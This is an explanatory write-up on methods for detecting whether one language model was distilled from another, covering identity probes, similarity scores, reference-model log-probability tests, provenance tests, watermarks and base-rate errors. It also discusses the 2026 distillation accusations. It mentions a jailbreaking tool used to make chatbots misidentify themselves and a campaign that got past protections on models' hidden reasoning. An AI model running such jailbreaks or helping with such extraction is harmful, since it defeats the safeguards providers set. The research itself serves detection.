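Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to get chatbots to misidentify themselves. They started with 50 questions about a chatbot's makers, half of them translations, and used an automated jailbreaking tool to wrap the questions in prompts that might get past a rehearsed answer. GPT-4o mini compared each reply with the known facts. Under the strict rule, a reply counted only if the chatbot claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max did this in about 25% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did.

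The researchers checked samples of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 96% to 100% of the strict positives. But this check only covered whether a reply contained a false identity. Two of the paper's results suggest that the test is poor at showing whether the developer had trained on the other model's answers.

Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, did not score highest. It mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, probably because its developers had cleaned up the data on this subject. Before chat training, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B claimed a false identity 21% of the time, while the chat version never did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 29% to 8%. Base models have had no preference training, so their false identities can't come from a contaminated reward, but they could come from web text.

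The test would probably miss most influence that came through preference data. A developer can delete company names from the chosen answers, as Olmo 3's developers did. A judge's labels and scores contain no names, so a chatbot trained on them would learn to call itself Claude only if it already did so occasionally and the judge rated those answers highly.

### Measuring how alike the answers are

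Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely each chatbot's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Phi-4 4.05, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. The scale has no cut-off that indicates training on GPT-4o's answers, and Phi-4 again falls in the middle.

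To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. This shows that copying raises the score, but some of their other figures suggest that a high score doesn't necessarily mean copying. On maths problems, six models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored between 3.24 and 3.78 for similarity to R1. R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, the same as OpenAI's own o1-mini. These scores are only roughly comparable because they use different reference models, but the models known to be trained on R1's answers resembled R1 less than R1 resembled a competitor's model. Two strong models that solve a problem correctly will often write similar solutions, whereas a weak model trained on a stronger one's answers makes mistakes the stronger one wouldn't.

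A chatbot's similarity to another model could in principle reveal a contaminated reward. If a reward model favours a rival's headings and closing offers, the trained chatbot will use more of them and resemble the rival more. However, a judge may reward traits that its own writing lacks. A small Qwen model learned to write very long answers when gpt-oss-120b graded it on medical questions, but nobody measured whether those answers read like gpt-oss-120b's.

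Comparing the finished chatbot with its version from before training would help, since this accounts for any resemblance to the other model that already existed. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tests whether evaluators can tell a teacher's answers from a student's, both before and after the student trains on them. Training made it harder, but not impossible, to pick out the teacher.

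### Comparing a chatbot with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, turned the before-and-after comparison into a test. It needs an earlier version of the suspect chatbot and the probabilities that both versions give to a text. The tester collects answers from several candidate teachers and calculates a score for each answer:

score = average log-probability per token in the suspect − average log-probability per token in the earlier version

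Suppose the average log-probability of candidate A's answers rises from −1.3 to −0.9, and that of candidate B's answers rises from −0.8 to −0.7. The suspect still assigns a higher average log-probability to B's answers, but A is the more likely teacher because its score, the increase in log-probability, is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for B.

The researchers trained small models on answers from three known teacher models and kept the 19 that improved. The test picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. In one trial, 32 training examples were enough. The test also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1's answers.

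Deciding whether any of the candidates was a teacher at all is harder. Rawat and colleagues did this by setting a threshold for the gap between the top two scores. The threshold gave the right decision in 63 of 76 cases when they set it using students of the same teachers, but in only 46 when they set it without the teacher in question. The full test, which also requires statistical significance, gave no false positives with the first threshold. With the second, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students when the true teacher was removed from the list.

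Ordinary answers left a much fainter signal than written-out reasoning. The full test confirmed all 12 students of the two reasoning teachers but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. When the researchers had only R1's final answers, the test no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. This seriously limits the test for Claude and GPT models, whose developers don't show users the full reasoning.

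This test seems the most likely of those described here to detect influence through preferences, because its score is nearly the same as DPO's implied reward. Both compare a trained model with an earlier copy. If the earlier version used in the test is DPO's reference model, the candidate with the highest score is roughly the one whose answers the reward favoured most, after adjusting for length. The same should hold after reinforcement learning, if training gets close enough to the optimum.

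But a sound reward also favours good answers, so if Claude's answers gained the most probability, Claude might have been the judge or might have written the best answers. A tester could reduce this problem by comparing only answers that people had rated equally good. Rawat and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, so nobody knows how well the score would work in either case.

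*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) tests for a teacher model's influence by examining routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A student model can inherit its teacher's routing pattern. When a tester can't see inside the models, the method trains a stand-in model on each model's text and compares the stand-ins. It reached 100% accuracy, but the test was a small laboratory one, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and versions of one small model as the students.

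### Testing whether one model was built from another

Other tests check whether a developer built its chatbot on another company's model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its possible parent the same short, random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Any two models will sometimes agree, so they also count how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect was built on the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control.

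For example, if the suspect matches the possible parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 310, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a million comparisons. On two collections totaling over 600 models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents.

Besides chance agreement, Nikolić and colleagues warn of another source of error: two independent models can agree unusually often if they trained on similar data or do the same specialised job. For example, two medical chatbots might look related if all the controls are general-purpose chatbots. The researchers also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

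*Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption. Its fingerprints require the source model's next-token scores but only ordinary replies from the suspect, which suits a company checking a rival's product. When both models' weights are public, a tester can compare the weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) does this with statistical tests, which it checked on 21 models that share a design and have documented histories.

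These tests should miss preference influence almost entirely. If a developer builds its chatbot on its own base model and its reward model on Google's Gemma, the chatbot contains none of Gemma's weights. A provenance test would correctly find no relationship to Gemma, even if the chatbot had picked up Gemma's preference for "love" over "freedom" through the reward. A positive result can still be useful. Hidden traits pass through a judge's scores most easily when the judge and the chatbot are versions of the same model, so an outsider who learns that they share a base has reason to look further.

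### Marks that a provider puts in its text

A provider can make copying easier to detect by watermarking its model's answers. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step. The model then chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

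*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the watermark's green tokens. Without a watermark, traces of another model's text were hard to detect in realistic conditions. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains how to test for this preference. The tester gives the suspect model some watermarked text, records which token it ranks as most likely at each step, and counts how many of those tokens are green. The tester must leave repeated phrases out of the count because the model may simply copy them.

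If half the vocabulary is green, a model with no exposure to the watermark should produce about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000. A count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high happens by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect's replies. They run the replies through a small model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make those replies more likely. They do the same for text that the teacher writes with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and remove the changes common to unmarked models. They flag the suspect if its direction of change is closer to the real key's than to any decoy's, which would happen by chance one time in a thousand.

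The researchers trained 1,200 student models on watermarked maths solutions for each version of the watermark. At that false alarm rate, the test detected 79% of the student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The mark survived further reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection from replies to about chance, although a tester with the weights and the original training text could still find the mark. The test also has to cover the subject of the marked text, because students that had learned from marked maths solutions showed almost no trace of the mark in ordinary conversation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) chooses marks that a student is likely to pick up, and reports stronger fingerprints than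 red and green lists produce at the same text quality.

Whether a watermark could pass through preference pairs is an open question. If a rival's marked answers usually win, DPO raises their probability relative to unmarked losing answers, so it could strengthen the chatbot's preference for green tokens. In PPO, the reward model would first have to learn that preference from the pairs, which seems much less likely. A mixed dataset would also dilute the mark. Chang and colleagues found that detection fell to chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked, and GPT-4 wrote only about 6% of UltraFeedback's answers.

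A judge's label or score is too short to carry a usable mark. Chang and colleagues list rubric and reward feedback among the ways one model's abilities can pass to another, but they tested only fine-tuning on copied solutions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how often its test detects influence that came only through preferences. A research team could find out with one small open model and two source models whose answers carry different watermarks. For each source, the team would train five versions of the open model:

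| Version | Source model's role |
| --- | --- |
| Copying | Writes the answers that the model learns to imitate |
| Preference pairs | Writes one answer in each pair, and people choose the winner |
| Labels | Chooses between two answers by the trained model |
| Scores | Grades the trained model's answers during GRPO |
| Control | None, because people label the trained model's own answers |

The team would repeat each run with several random seeds, then have testers who don't know which model is which apply every test to every version. Using two sources lets the team check whether a test identifies the right one or always picks the stronger writer, which would mean it is measuring quality.

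The team would also have to check that the influence had taken hold, for example by measuring changes in refusals, response length and favourite phrases. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a test that found nothing had missed the influence or there was none to find. The evidence so far suggests that all the tests would do well at detecting copying, but only the before-and-after score would have much chance of detecting influence through labels or scores, and identity questions would detect neither of those two.

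### How a test with few false alarms can mislead

Suppose an outsider tests 100 chatbots for training on one company's answers, and ten developers really did query that company's model to get them. The test catches 80% of these cases, and in trials with unrelated models it raised a false alarm 5% of the time. It should flag 8 of the 10 guilty developers and 4.5 of the 90 innocent ones:

share of flags that are right = 8 / (8 + 4.5) = 64%

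But chatbots are usually related. Many were trained on the same public datasets and web pages, including conversations that people had copied from ChatGPT. Suppose that 60 of the 90 innocent developers used such text and that the false alarm rate for them is 30%. I made up that rate, but Rawat and colleagues' test identified a wrong teacher for 5 of 19 students, or 26%, in its harder setting.

| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Share that are right |
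| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent chatbots are all unrelated to the company's model | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 60 of the 90 share text with it | 8 | 19.5 | 29% |
| As above, but the guilty developers used the model only as a judge, and the test catches 10% | 1 | 19.5 | 5% |
| Watermark test that catches 45%, with 0.1% false alarms | 4.5 | 0.1 | 98% |

In the second row, about seven in ten accusations would be wrong. The chatbots in those cases may have learned from the company's text, as the test indicated, without their developers having collected it from the company's model.

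The watermark test does much better because shared style and subjects don't make a chatbot favour one secret key over 999 others. This advantage may shrink as marked text spreads across the web and into public datasets, since an innocent developer could then train on a lot of it.

Published accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. In Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection, 383 of 531 models derived from another model in the set. Among chatbots where derivation is rare, a larger share of the same test's positive results would be false alarms.

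Other evidence changes the starting probability. If records of requests had already put the probability that one developer was guilty at 50%, a flag from the test in the second row would raise it to 79%.

### The evidence behind the accusations of 2026

American companies and agencies based their 2026 accusations mainly on such records. Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot AI because details of the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and it checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against MiniMax's published plans. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI is largely about how the companies gained access through resellers, proxies and shared subscriptions.

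*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 30 September 2026) describes a coordinated effort to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, beginning in the first week of July. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is about four prompts per user, too few for most of the accounts to stand out individually. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

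OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson, writing for CyberScoop, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link and declined to share more "for security reasons". The prompt counts support the claim that somebody ran a large campaign, but readers have only OpenAI's word for who it was.

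Such records can't show what went into a finished model, but unlike any test in this section, they do show requests to grade answers. If DeepSeek in effect used Claude as a reward model, as Just Security summarises that allegation, Anthropic's records may be the only evidence of it outside DeepSeek. An independent auditor with access to both the records and the suspect model could check each against the other.

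There is also a little behavioural evidence. Thairath Online reports that a 90-question comparison involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 found notably similar results, but similar answers can have many causes. Moonshot publishes its Kimi models openly, so outsiders could try the before-and-after test on K3 with an earlier Kimi model as the reference. But they would lack the full reasoning of the Claude and GPT models they wanted to compare it with, and the test failed completely without R1's reasoning.

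A watermark can't settle the case of Kimi K3 either. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, but Kimi K3 was already public in July. Later models from any of the accused companies could carry the mark if they learned from enough Claude text, but only Anthropic or someone it trusts with the key could check for it.
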